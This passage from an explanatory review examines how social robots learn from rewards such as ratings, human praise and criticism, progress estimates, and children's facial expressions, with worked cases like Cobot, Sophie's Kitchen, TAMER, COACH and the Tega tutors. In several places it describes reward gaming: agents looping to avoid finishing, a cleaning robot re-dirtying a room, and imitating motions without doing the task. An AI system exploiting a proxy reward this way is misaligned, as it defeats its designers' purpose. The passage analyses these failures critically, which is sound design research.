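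| Normal, detailed | 240 | 60.8% | 105 | 36.2% | 18 | 50.0% |
| Fast, concise | 16 | 37.5% | 114 | 38.6% | 27 | 44.4% |
| Fast, detailed | 43 | 55.8% | 8 | 0% | 117 | 59.8% |

Under the rating reward, the robot used normal-detailed in 50.0% of encounters, although normal-concise had the highest success rate by the end. Normal-detailed had been ahead at the halfway point, and the robot had already used it many times when normal-concise overtook it. Under the closing reward, normal-concise was the most used and most successful style. Under the turns reward, the robot chose slow-concise most often, in 42.4% of encounters, although fast-detailed did better by 0.2 percentage points.

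The experimenters suggest reasons for each result. A normal pace is familiar and easy to follow, which would please people who rate the robot. Short answers let a visitor finish and say goodbye. A slow, brief robot may seem approachable enough to invite another question, and a fast, talkative one may be entertaining. The experimenters did not test these explanations, and the one for closings fits the data poorly. If detailed answers kept people from closing the conversation, normal-detailed should have done badly too, but it succeeded 36.2% of the time.

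### Lucky and unlucky starts

The two zeros in the closing column rest on very few encounters. The robot tried fast-detailed only eight times under that reward, and five of those tries were in the opening phase, when it used every style equally. If a style's true success rate is p, the chance of eight failures in a row is (1 − p)⁸, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 31%. The data are therefore compatible with fast-detailed closing nearly a third of its conversations, almost as many as slow-concise.

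Thompson sampling makes such results more likely. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that when an algorithm prefers options that have done well so far, the observed success rates are on average too low. An option with a lucky start gets more tries, which bring its average back towards its true rate, while one with an unlucky start gets few tries, so its average stays low. In their simplest example, an algorithm tries two options once each and then retries the one that did better. If both options succeed half the time, the observed rate of each averages about 44%.

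The bias also complicates comparisons between the leading styles. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) shows, for a related family of algorithms, that this bias distorts statistical tests most when several options tie for best. Four styles nearly tied under the closing reward, with success rates between 33.3% and 39.2%. Chance could easily produce that spread, as it could the 2.5-point gap between the two best styles under the rating reward.

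Some data from the opening encounters under the turns reward were lost, leaving three or four tries for each style. Slow-concise, normal-concise and fast-detailed succeeded every time, while the other three styles each failed at least once. The robot went on to use the three styles with perfect starts in 89% of all encounters. Those styles may have been better or may just have had lucky starts.

One way to find out is to use every style equally often, which the experimenters also did for 450 encounters. Each style has the same number of tries under all three rewards, so they evidently scored each encounter with all three.

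| Style, chosen equally often | Tries | Rating | Closing | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 74 | 41.9% | 27.0% | 40.5% |
| Slow, detailed | 72 | 40.3% | 29.2% | 51.4% |
| Normal, concise | 78 | 62.8% | 24.4% | 47.4% |
| Normal, detailed | 76 | 56.6% | 43.4% | 64.5% |
| Fast, concise | 76 | 73.7% | 50.0% | 67.1% |
| Fast, detailed | 74 | 71.6% | 47.3% | 75.7% |

Here the two fast styles ranked highest under every reward, and fast-detailed closed 35 of its 74 conversations. The order of the other styles depended on the reward; normal-concise, for example, came third on ratings and last on closings. But a designer who had only this table would probably choose a fast robot whichever reward they preferred.

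The experimenters put these figures in an appendix because they collected them mainly on holidays, whereas most of the learning took place on weekdays, and they judged the visitors too different for a fair comparison. Slow-concise reached two turns in 59.6% of encounters during learning but 40.5% in the appendix data, a gap too wide to attribute confidently to chance, which supports their judgment. Because the visitors may have differed, the figures also can't show whether learning helped. The robot succeeded in 57.3%, 35.8% and 57.0% of encounters while learning from ratings, closings and turns, and choosing styles equally often gave 58.0%, 36.9% and 57.8%.

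The three learning runs also differed in day and floor. The experimenters ran two rewards at a time, one on each floor, and started the third when one of these finished. They ran each reward only once. Two runs with the same reward might have ended with different favourite styles, so without a repeat we cannot tell how much of the difference between the three columns comes from the rewards.

### Crowds, company and motives

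The experimenters also watched the videos to see whether the best style depended on the situation. They noted whether bystanders were present, whether the visitor was alone, whether the visitor asked for directions, and why the visitor had approached the robot. They sorted these reasons into four motives (function, experiment, curiosity and education) taken from an earlier mall study, *What Drives You to Interact?* (Koike, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025). Motives are hard to see on video, and when several people coded the same tenth of the data, their agreement was only moderate (0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

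A statistical model for each reward then estimated how these factors changed the odds of success. With bystanders present, normal-detailed and fast-concise were less likely than slow-concise to reach two turns. Visitors with an educational motive were more likely to give high ratings to normal-concise, normal-detailed and fast-detailed than to slow-concise. In one-to-one encounters, normal-concise did relatively well at reaching a closing.

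The experimenters also conclude that people on their own rated the robot lower than groups did. They base this on an estimate that a lone visitor's odds of giving a high rating were about a fifth of a group's, but that estimate applies only to the slow-concise style, which is the model's baseline. For the normal-detailed style, a lone visitor's estimated odds in the same model were about 1.5 times a group's.

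All of these estimates are uncertain. Of the 114 effects in the three models, ten were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone could produce about six. Some combinations of style and situation were so rare that their effects can barely be measured. The educational motive multiplied the relative odds of a high rating for normal-concise by about 16, but the margin of error runs from 1 to 250.

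It is also unclear which visitors the models cover. The models for ratings and turns use 870 and 892 encounters, far more than the 480 and 467 in the learning runs, so they probably include the holiday data. The model for closings seems to use the holiday data alone. It uses 450 encounters, and its null deviance, which depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, matches the 166 closings in the holiday run.

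### Choosing a reward to suit the purpose

The experimenters mainly advise choosing a reward that matches what the operator wants, whether that is satisfied visitors, clean endings to conversations or longer conversations. They also recommend letting the robot take the situation into account, for instance with a contextual bandit, which learns a separate estimate for each kind of situation. Because the best style may change during the day, they suggest methods that give old results less weight. Their own software could do this, but they left the feature off. For longer deployments, they propose rewarding outcomes that take time to appear, such as return visits.

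The advice about purpose is sound, even if the mall data only weakly support it, but it is hard to follow. Sota's main job was to give directions, and none of the three rewards measured whether anyone reached the right shop, so an operator may have to settle for a proxy.

In a bedding shop, several of the same researchers recorded both an easy proxy, the number of passers-by who stopped, and the number of purchases. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) compared four days without a robot, four days with a Sota at the entrance, and four days with the Sota on a display stand. The robot did not learn. The share of passers-by who stopped rose from 0.73% without the robot to 1.50% with it at the entrance and 2.48% with it on the stand. Among those who stopped, however, the share who entered the shop fell from 32% to 20% and then to 9%, and the share who bought something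 fell from 11.6% to 5.5% and then to 2.6%.

Part of the explanation is that the robot attracted people who were unlikely to buy bedding. Children on their own made up 3% of the groups that stopped when there was no robot, and 40% when it was on its stand. Clerks also approached a smaller share of the people who stopped, 20% without the robot and 5% with it on the stand, and told the researchers that they did not like to interrupt a customer who was talking to it. There were 17, 18 and 13 purchases in the three conditions, each with 20,000 to 22,000 passers-by, and no statistically significant difference in the purchase rate. A reward for getting people to stop would have scored the robot on its stand more than three times as high as having no robot, even though the shop sold no more bedding.

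## Robots trained by people's praise and criticism

People watching a robot can judge each action as it happens, with a button, a click or a word, whereas a shopper who rates a guide robot judges the whole encounter after it ends. A learning program can use the judgements of each action as its reward. But the program treats every signal as a score for what it has just done, while people also use praise and criticism to encourage the robot, give it directions and ask it for corrections.

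### A chat-room character with 254 trainers

*Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes one of the first programs to learn from people in this way, a software character in LambdaMOO. LambdaMOO was a text-only online world where people moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" to act out gestures. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic (in four ways), comment on the mood of the room, introduce two people, or start a "roll call" (in two ways). A roll call was a local game in which someone announced a sentiment and everyone who shared it joined in.

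Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot also counted hugs as weaker rewards and spanks as weaker punishments. It credited this feedback to whichever of these nine actions it had taken most recently. Cobot answered questions by fixed rules instead, so a hug for a good answer might reward an unrelated roll call. Reward also did not determine all of Cobot's behavior. According to the group's longer account, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), the experimenters and a few friendly users first worked out in a private room how often Cobot should speak, because LambdaMOO's users had little patience with chatter from programs.

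Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so people reacted to at most about one action in twenty. Of these users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One of those 15, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

These trainers wanted different things. User M rewarded roll calls, User O disliked them when they were repetitive, and User S preferred social comments, which described the mood of the room. A single shared reward function would have let User M dominate, so Isbell and colleagues had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user and act on a mixture of the policies of everyone present. User M's policy chose roll calls 99% of the time. User S's chose social comments 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random policy. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll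 calls when User M entered the room and back when User M left. For most users, however, the learned policy stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback or had no consistent preferences.

Mixing policies is one way to serve several people at once, as the robot bartender had to. It gives each person's favourite action a turn instead of finding a compromise, so if two people have opposite favourites but the same second choice, it will rarely pick that second choice. It also gives more influence to people who train it. A user who would like Cobot to be quiet but never types "punish" keeps a near-random policy, which chooses silence only about one time in nine.

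Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so an action they enjoyed at first could later irritate them. Satisfied users also gave less feedback, as Users M and S did when Cobot came to match their preferences. Because average reward can fall whether users are satisfied or bored, the experimenters instead compared each policy with the rewards its user had given. For Users M and S, the two agreed closely. This is good evidence that Cobot learned what its keenest trainers rewarded, but not that anyone else in the Living Room enjoyed its behaviour.

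### Rewards for the next action

Isbell and colleagues had to infer what people meant from what they typed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied trainers' intentions more directly, with a video game called Sophie's Kitchen. Eighteen people trained Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Sophie learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. Trainers dragged the mouse up to send a reward of up to +1, or down for a punishment of up to −1. They could also click on an object to show that their feedback was about it. The algorithm ignored these clicks, which the experimenters recorded only to see what people would try to communicate.

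Thirteen people completed the training, one failed, and a software error interrupted the other four. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many trainers used them to tell Sophie what to do next. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a suggestion to pick it up.

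Q-learning can't use such a suggestion as guidance, because it credits the reward to the action just taken. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and the trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1 to mean "take this now". If all the estimates involved were zero before, Sophie's learning rate of 0.3 raises the value of putting down the spoon to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl doesn't change.

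On average, 69.8% of trainers' rewards were positive, and most people gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was still doing badly. Some said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have felt bad about punishing it or concluded that punishment didn't work. A Q-learning program shows the effect of a punishment only when it returns to the same situation, so the punishment can seem to have had no effect at first.

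Trainers gave Sophie 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session, whereas feedback to Cobot had dwindled. Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to people realizing that their feedback was working. Sophie's trainers also sat through a single session and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well Sophie could bake alone, while Cobot's trainers were unpaid and had five months to lose interest. A household robot's owner would probably be more like Cobot's trainers.

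Thomaz and Breazeal, in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, responded by changing the algorithm in three ways:

- Guidance got its own channel. A right-click put a yellow square around an object, and Sophie then chose only among actions involving that object. The click affected the choice of action but not the estimated values.
- Before acting, Sophie looked for one second at the object of each action it was considering. A long series of glances showed the trainer that the program was uncertain and left time for guidance.
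- After a punishment, Sophie reversed its last action if it could, for example by putting down what it had picked up. The punishment still lowered the action's value, but the trainer also saw an immediate response.

The third change treats criticism as both a low score and a request to undo something. *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, develops the idea that people use praise and criticism differently. Thomaz and Breazeal also gave trainers a separate way to express encouragement, but the algorithm treated it as an ordinary reward.

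Later studies tested modified versions of the game with about 200 people. Guidance improved learning, the signs of uncertainty changed how people taught, and treating praise and criticism differently made learning more efficient and robust. The group also worked with a physical robot, Leonardo, because gaze and gestures can show a teacher what a robot has understood. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite an experiment with another robot, Nao, as evidence that guidance is the most natural form of interactive learning and needs the least data. But guidance requires the trainer to know a good next step as well as recognize a bad one.

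Sorting messages in this way is harder when people don't use a mouse to send them. Broekens notes in *Robot Learning from Feedback* that a robot first has to detect a signal, then decide whether it refers to the past or the future, and then decide how to use it. Even when the signal is pure feedback, a program can add it to an existing reward, treat it as a direct estimate of an action's value, or add it to such an estimate.

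### TAMER and the robot Nexi

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, comes close to the second of these uses. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback and then does whatever it predicts the trainer will like best. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, applied it in 2013 to Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. The method repeats four steps:

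1. The robot takes an action a in a state s, and the trainer presses a button for +1 or −1, or does nothing.
2. The program works out which action the trainer was probably judging. On Nexi, it assumed that people react after 0.2 to 0.8 seconds and spread the credit over that period. If Nexi finished turning half a second before the press, the turn and the action after it each got half.
3. The program uses these examples to fit a model, written R̂_H(s, a), of the feedback the trainer would give to each action in each state.
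4. In the next state, the robot chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{R}_H(s, a')$$

Nexi's state consisted of two numbers, the distance and the direction of an object that the trainer moved around the floor. The robot could turn left, turn right, drive forward or stay still. To predict the feedback for an action, the program averaged the feedback for that action in the most similar earlier states, giving less weight to less similar ones. The number of examples it averaged was the square root of the total for that action, rounded down, so after nine examples of turning left it averaged the closest three. One mistaken press therefore had less effect as training went on.

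Knox taught Nexi five behaviours with the same algorithm.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Drive up to the object and stop close to it | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet (60 cm) away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Look away | Turn until it faced the other way | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still with the object in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
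| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind it, as if repelled | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

The second behaviour is a social norm. Knox taught it by pressing the buttons according to where the robot stopped, without writing down a distance. A different trainer could have taught the same robot to stand further away.

Several earlier sessions failed because the action Knox saw didn't always match the one the program recorded. Nexi took time to speed up or slow down when it changed actions, so the program might record a right turn while the robot still appeared to be standing still, and credit Knox's feedback to the wrong action. The experimenters made each action last long enough for a trainer to see it and respond, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others.

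Training failed most often because the motion-capture system lost track of the object. When the object moved out of range of the system's infrared cameras, the program kept using its last known position. Knox might then punish Nexi for ignoring an object behind it, while the program recorded a punishment for staying still with the object in front. The experimenters added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and training then succeeded for the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. By then Knox also had a better training strategy and half a day's more practice, so the alarm may not fully explain the improvement.

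Knox was also the only trainer, and he had invented TAMER with Stone. His results show that feedback alone can teach a physical robot several behaviours, but not that a nurse or a shop assistant could do the same in seven minutes. Other people might have more trouble when they and the robot perceive different things, since they would not know what it could sense. Knox and colleagues cite a related experiment in which Crick and colleagues let some people see only what a robot sensed while they controlled it. These people did the task worse than those with a full video view, but the robot learned more from them.

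Because some mistakes are too serious to make even once, Knox, Breazeal and Stone redesigned TAMER in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* to accept feedback on what a robot was about to do. They planned to use Nexi's expressive face and body to signal its intentions, so that the trainer could object in time. Sophie's glances had already invited guidance before an action, and this design extended the idea to criticism.

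### Why TAMER ignores later feedback

TAMER chooses the robot's next action by comparing only the feedback it predicts for each option, which is equivalent to using a discount factor of zero. Knox and colleagues justify this by arguing that trainers already consider an action's consequences when they judge it. For example, a trainer might praise a robot for turning towards a door because the door is the way out. Adding the praise the robot would later receive at the door would count the same benefit twice.

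Generous trainers provide a second reason. Suppose that 80% of a trainer's signals are +1 and 20% are −1, whatever the robot does. Each step is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that goes round in circles forever can expect a return of

$$\frac{0.6}{1-0.99} = 60,$$

while a robot that finishes its task in five steps, after which the feedback stops, can expect only

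$$0.6\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + 0.99^4) \approx 2.9.$$

The program therefore learns to avoid finishing. To make finishing the better choice, the trainer would have to add about 59 points to the last step, but the button is worth only 1. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, the two returns are 2.4 and about 1.8, so the incentive to avoid finishing is much weaker. Most earlier systems that learned from human reward used unusually low discount factors, which helps to explain why they worked.

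Real trainers don't praise at random, and many would start to punish a robot for going round in circles, but some would not. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) describes earlier work by Knox and Stone on these "positive reward circuits". When people trained a TAMER program to play Tetris, 17% of them kept giving positive feedback although it played terribly. A small penalty for each step doesn't solve the problem. Thomaz and Breazeal deducted 0.04 in every state short of the goal to make Sophie efficient, but feedback averaging 0.6 would outweigh that penalty fifteen to one.

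If the robot ignores future feedback, the trainer has to teach it which way to turn at every corner, because a reward at the destination doesn't teach it which turns lead there. Knox and Stone later built a version that took future feedback into account and worked in a grid world with 30 states, but it needed more development for larger tasks.

A discount factor of zero also leaves part of the problem with generous trainers unsolved. Nexi did not explore at random, because the trainer could punish an action to make it try another. The model predicted zero feedback for actions the robot had never tried. An action that had earned slightly more praise than criticism would therefore rank above every untried one, and the robot would repeat it until the trainer criticized it. A trainer reluctant to punish the robot may never discover that it could have done better.

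### Praise relative to current behaviour

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback throughout training. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes instead that people judge an action against what the robot usually does. Reinforcement learning has a name for this comparison, the advantage:

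$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the return the robot can expect if it behaves as usual, and Q(s, a) is the return if it takes action a first. Suppose a robot usually ignores visitors, which is worth 2 points, and then turns to face someone, which is worth 3. A trainer who judges by comparison gives it +1. Weeks later the robot usually turns and says hello, which is worth 5, so turning without a greeting now gets −2. TAMER would treat the two signals as conflicting ratings of turning and average them, whereas COACH treats both as correct because each compares turning with what the robot usually did at the time.

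COACH uses a signal f to adjust the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(a | s) for the probability of choosing action a in state s, the basic correction is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

which makes the action more likely if f is positive and less likely if it is negative. The program doesn't add up the praise it expects in future, so an endless loop offers it no growing total. Steady generosity also does less damage. If a trainer adds the same bonus to the feedback for every action, each action gets an extra push in proportion to how often the robot takes it, and these pushes cancel out on average because the probabilities must still add up to 1. They cancel only over many trials, however, and not at all if the trainer is especially kind about mistakes.

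It is less clear whether people judge by comparison. If they did, feedback should fade once a robot behaves as they wish, because its behaviour is then no better than usual. Users M and S did give Cobot less feedback as it learned. But praise and criticism should also roughly balance for a robot that isn't improving, and Sophie's trainers gave mostly praise from the start. Their feedback probably mixed comparison with encouragement. Neither Cobot nor Sophie's Kitchen was designed to test whether people judge by comparison. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list one simulated navigation experiment that used people's critiques as an advantage function.

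### A pilot study of cuteness

If people are reluctant to criticize robots, they may be even more reluctant to criticize a cute one. Eggers and colleagues tested this with 14 participants and a robot arm that had to pick up a plush toy and put it in the right place. A tablet on the robot displayed one of two faces, which differed only in the size and position of the eyes. Participants watched four recordings with each face (two successes and two failures) and pressed "p" for positive or "n" for negative feedback throughout.

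Participants found the face with larger, lower eyes cuter, rating it 4.0 out of 5 on average against 2.79 for the other. They gave the cute robot 2.65 positive signals for each negative one, and the other robot 1.71. The difference is large but uncertain. Its p-value was 0.061, above the usual threshold of 0.05, in a one-sided test for an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.12. The robot's gripper also stopped working for part of the study, and ratings depended on which face people saw first. Eggers and colleagues conclude at one point that cuteness has a statistical effect on feedback, but in their analysis they more accurately call the result a trend that needs further study.

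The participants also knew that the robot would not respond, because the experimenters had told them their feedback was for later use. They therefore could not see whether criticism improved the robot's performance. Someone training a robot live might become stricter or give up.

Eggers and colleagues also modified TAMER to correct for overly generous trainers. When a trainer praised bad actions too often, the new version began randomly turning some of the praise into criticism. The researchers tested both versions in a small grid world with pits and a monster, using feedback that was two-thirds positive. Ordinary TAMER never scored above −18. The modified version did better but stayed below zero for all ten episodes. However, it identified undeserved praise by comparing the trainer's feedback with the grid world's own reward function, which a robot learning to greet people would not have.

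### Asking for progress instead of approval

Another option is to ask people a question where kindness is less likely to affect the answer. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people what percentage of a task a robot had completed and compared the answers with ordinary ratings from 0 to 100.

In one of their online experiments, two groups of 18 people watched a robot arm make tea. One group estimated progress and the other rated the robot as it went along. The table gives their average answers at the last step of four versions of the task.

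| What happened | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The robot did everything correctly | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| It dropped the cup onto the table but finished the task | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| It failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without one | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| It dropped the cup at the beginning and carried on | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last row, people gave a robot that had failed to make tea an average of 91 points, apparently because its final movements looked fine. A program trained on those ratings could learn to perform the motions of making tea without a cup. Estimating the robot's progress took people no longer than rating it, and their questionnaire answers showed no significant difference in effort.

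Yu and colleagues then invited 40 passers-by in a university building to steer a robot arm that added toppings to ice cream. The arm replayed each person's attempt, pausing ten times so that the person could give both kinds of feedback. People's progress estimates varied less than their ratings, with an average standard deviation of 11.6 compared with 25.5. A final progress estimate below 90 correctly identified every failed attempt. The researchers also inferred a reward function that would explain the recorded attempts. Its average correlation was 0.83 with the progress estimates and 0.19 with the ratings.

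That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the reward was inferred from the same attempts that people were judging and so is not an independent measure of success. Most attempts also moved fairly steadily towards a finished dessert, so any signal that rises over time might correlate well with a reward inferred from them. Yu and colleagues did not train a robot on progress, so they don't know whether it would learn better that way.

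Rewarding progress would at least make endless loops less attractive. If a designer rewarded the change in progress at each step, a robot that went from 40% to 60% and back would gain 20 points and then lose them, apart from a small effect of discounting. Yu and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns points for each room it cleans, and so keeps dirtying one room to clean it again. An observer who reported progress would notice that the rest of the house was no cleaner.

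The method needs a task with a recognizable beginning and end. A guide robot could ask how much of the way to the shop a visitor has covered, but Cobot's users had no end point in mind when they rewarded a roll call. A person would also find it hard to say what percentage of the task a companion robot has completed when it is comforting someone.

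## Tutor and companion robots rewarded by faces, attention and comfort

A robot that gets its reward from people's faces needs no buttons, ratings or estimates of progress. This suits a robot that teaches small children, since few four-year-olds would keep rating a tutor throughout a lesson. But the designer has to assume that software can tell from a face how a child feels, and that a child who feels good is also learning. Two experiments with Tega, a furry, brightly coloured robot from the MIT Media Lab that is about 28 centimetres tall, provide evidence on both assumptions.

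### Spanish lessons scored by facial expression

*Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, 2016) describes how the robot Tega played a tablet game with children aged three to five in three preschool classrooms near Boston. A cartoon toucan on the tablet taught Spanish words, and Tega acted as the child's teammate. Each time the child finished a task or ran out of time, Tega chose either to show one of six moods or to do nothing. For example, it could act excited and say "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!" or yawn and say "I'm tired".

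A phone beside the robot ran Affdex, a commercial program that estimates emotions from facial expressions. It gave two numbers. Valence, V, ran from −100 to 100 and estimated how unpleasant or pleasant the child's feelings were. Engagement, E, ran from 0 to 100. The reward was:

$$r = 0.4 \times \frac{V + 100}{2} + 0.6 \times E$$

A child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 70 therefore earned the robot 24 + 42 = 66 points out of 100. One point of engagement was worth as much as three points of valence. The robot's state included whether the child's last answer was right, but the reward did not, so the robot could earn all 100 points from a delighted child who got every word wrong.

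Tega used SARSA to learn a separate policy for each child. SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the action the robot takes next instead of the best one available. Tega's initial policy was to mirror the child's mood, with a bias towards negative reactions when the child was wrong or had stopped using the tablet. The robot chose 75% of its reactions at random in the first session and 25% from the third session on. For the control group, it kept the initial policy throughout.

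Thirty-four children each took part in up to seven sessions over two months. Gordon and colleagues excluded seven who completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken directions, leaving nine children in each group. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the control robot, a significant difference (p = 0.025). On the reward's scale, that 25-point gap equals 5 points out of 100.

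Engagement made up 60% of the reward but hardly changed in response to the robot. When the experimenters compared the ten seconds before and after each of Tega's movements, engagement changed significantly only after the yawn, when it fell while valence rose. They therefore predicted that learning would improve only valence, and tested that outcome. The prediction was reasonable, but they made it after seeing which measure changed in the same experiment. Weighting engagement so heavily probably also slowed learning. If a noise in the classroom distracted a child, the program would attribute the drop in engagement to whatever Tega had just done.

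Variety may explain part of the result. Gordon and colleagues do not report whether the control robot ever chose reactions at random. If it did not, it was more repetitive than the learning robot, and children may have tired of it. A control robot that varied its reactions without learning would have separated the effect of variety from that of learning.

The children learned some of the Spanish words, especially those the game repeated most, such as "blue" and "monkey". Gordon and colleagues do not compare the two groups' vocabulary, so the experiment is evidence that the learning robot improved children's measured mood, but not that it taught them better. The robot also never observed a child in a sustained negative mood, so it could not learn how to help upset children, who might need a supportive companion most.

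### A reward for what the child learned

Three years later, Park, Grover and colleagues, in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization*, added learning to the reward. Tega now told stories to bilingual children and English learners aged four to six. It told a story from a library of 81 picture books, asked questions along the way, and then invited the child to retell the story. The program treated each sentence as an action, which it classified by whether it contained a word new to the child and whether its grammar was below, at or above the child's level. The policy it learned guided the choice of the next book. The reward gave equal weight to two scores:

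$$r = 0.5 \times \text{engagement} + 0.5 \times \text{learning}$$

The engagement score combined the child's facial expressions with whether the child answered the robot's question. Affdex estimated arousal, meaning how strongly the face was moving, and the program sorted the estimates into quartiles numbered n = 1 to 4. The score was 25n if the child answered and 25(n − 5) if not. Answering therefore added 125 points at any level of arousal, while arousal alone could change the score by at most 75. As a result, a child in the lowest quartile who answered scored higher (25) than a child in the highest quartile who stayed silent (−25).

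The learning score depended on the retelling:

$$\text{learning} = \begin{cases} -100 & \text{if no phrase matched the robot's sentence} \\ 0 & \text{for a match with known words and easy grammar} \\ +50 & \text{for a match with either a new word or grammar at or above the child's level} \\ +100 & \text{for a match with both} \end{cases}$$

Once a child had used a word, the program added it to that child's list of known words, so the same word could not keep earning the bonus for new vocabulary. The handshake robot lacked this kind of safeguard.

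### How the weights choose between stories

Suppose an easy sentence amuses a girl, and her arousal is in the top quartile when she answers the robot's question. Her engagement score is 100, but she repeats only words she already knew, so her learning score is 0. With a harder sentence, her arousal is in the second quartile when she answers, so her engagement score is 50. She later repeats both a new word and the sentence's difficult grammar, so her learning score is 100. If w is the weight on engagement and 1 − w is the weight on learning, the reward is 100w for the easy sentence and 100 − 50w for the harder one.

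| Weight on engagement | Easy sentence | Hard sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.67 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 60 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 |

With Park and colleagues' equal weights, the hard sentence earns the higher reward here. The easy one earns more if the weight on engagement is above two-thirds, and it would always earn more under a reward that left out learning, as the Spanish game's did.

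The penalty of 100 for an unsuccessful retelling makes a hard sentence riskier to choose. Suppose the girl can always repeat the easy sentence, but repeats the hard one only with probability p. With equal weights, the hard sentence now earns 100p − 25 points on average, so it beats the easy sentence's 50 points only if p is above 75%. The easy sentence would score higher even if she picked up the hard one two times out of three. Park and colleagues included engagement partly to stop the robot from always choosing the most complex book, and the penalty also discourages that choice. The robot receives the same penalty when a shy child understood the story but said little as when a child learned nothing.

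### Better vocabulary, but from which part of the reward?

Park and colleagues divided 67 children from 12 classrooms into three groups. In the first, Tega learned a policy for each child over six to eight weekly sessions. In the second, an otherwise identical Tega followed a fixed curriculum of books. The third group took the tests but never met the robot. Children in both robot groups heard four stories that contained 25 unfamiliar target words, such as "donned" in place of "put on". On the test, children had to pick the right picture out of four for each word, so guessing would give an error rate of about 75%.

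| Group | Errors before | Errors after three months |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 79% | 75% |
| Robot with a fixed curriculum | 75% | 61% |
| Robot with a learned policy | 74% | 51% |

The two robot groups differed by two or three words per child, which is statistically significant (p = 0.028). Unlike the Spanish game, this experiment shows an improvement in learning over a robot that did not adapt. Park and colleagues also state in their abstract that children with the adaptive robot used more of the target grammar, but they report no figures for this.

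It is less certain that the robot had learned what suited each child. By the end, it had tried each of the 120 combinations of state and action fewer than four times on average. Park and colleagues take as strong evidence of personalization that any two children's policies preferred the same action in only 21% of states. But two policies that picked one of the six actions at random would agree in about 17% of states, so the low agreement could mean either that the policies fitted different children or that they were mostly noise.

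The comparison doesn't show which part of the reward helped, either. The fixed-curriculum and adaptive robots differed in their whole method of choosing books, including the difficulty of the version of each target story that the child heard. A robot rewarded for learning alone might have taught at least as many words. To measure the effect of using the child's face in the reward, the experimenters would have needed a group with an adaptive robot that ignored it.

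Their other evidence of engagement is ambiguous. Wrist sensors measured the electrical conductance of the children's skin, which rises with arousal. It was higher in the adaptive group, but it was already higher during the opening chat, before the robot had told that day's story. Children in this group leaned forward more often while the robot told its story and while they retold it. They also leaned back more often, so the movement could mean keen attention or fidgeting.

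Rewarding a tutor for learning gains does not guarantee that its students will learn more. Georgila, Core and colleagues (2019) trained a program to tutor interpersonal skills, using a reward that included both learners' confidence and their learning gains. Its users became more confident than those of the comparison system, but did not learn significantly more. When a reward is a weighted sum, a program may increase the total mainly by improving whichever term is easier to change.

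### Laughter and comfort

For a robot comedian, the listener's reaction is much closer to the goal. In *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot*, Weber, Ritschel and colleagues (2018) had Reeti, a robot with an expressive face, entertain one listener at a time. It had 19 grimaces, 23 sounds and 108 jokes of three types, and learned which types and combinations the listener liked best. Within a type it picked at random, so that it would not keep repeating its most successful joke.

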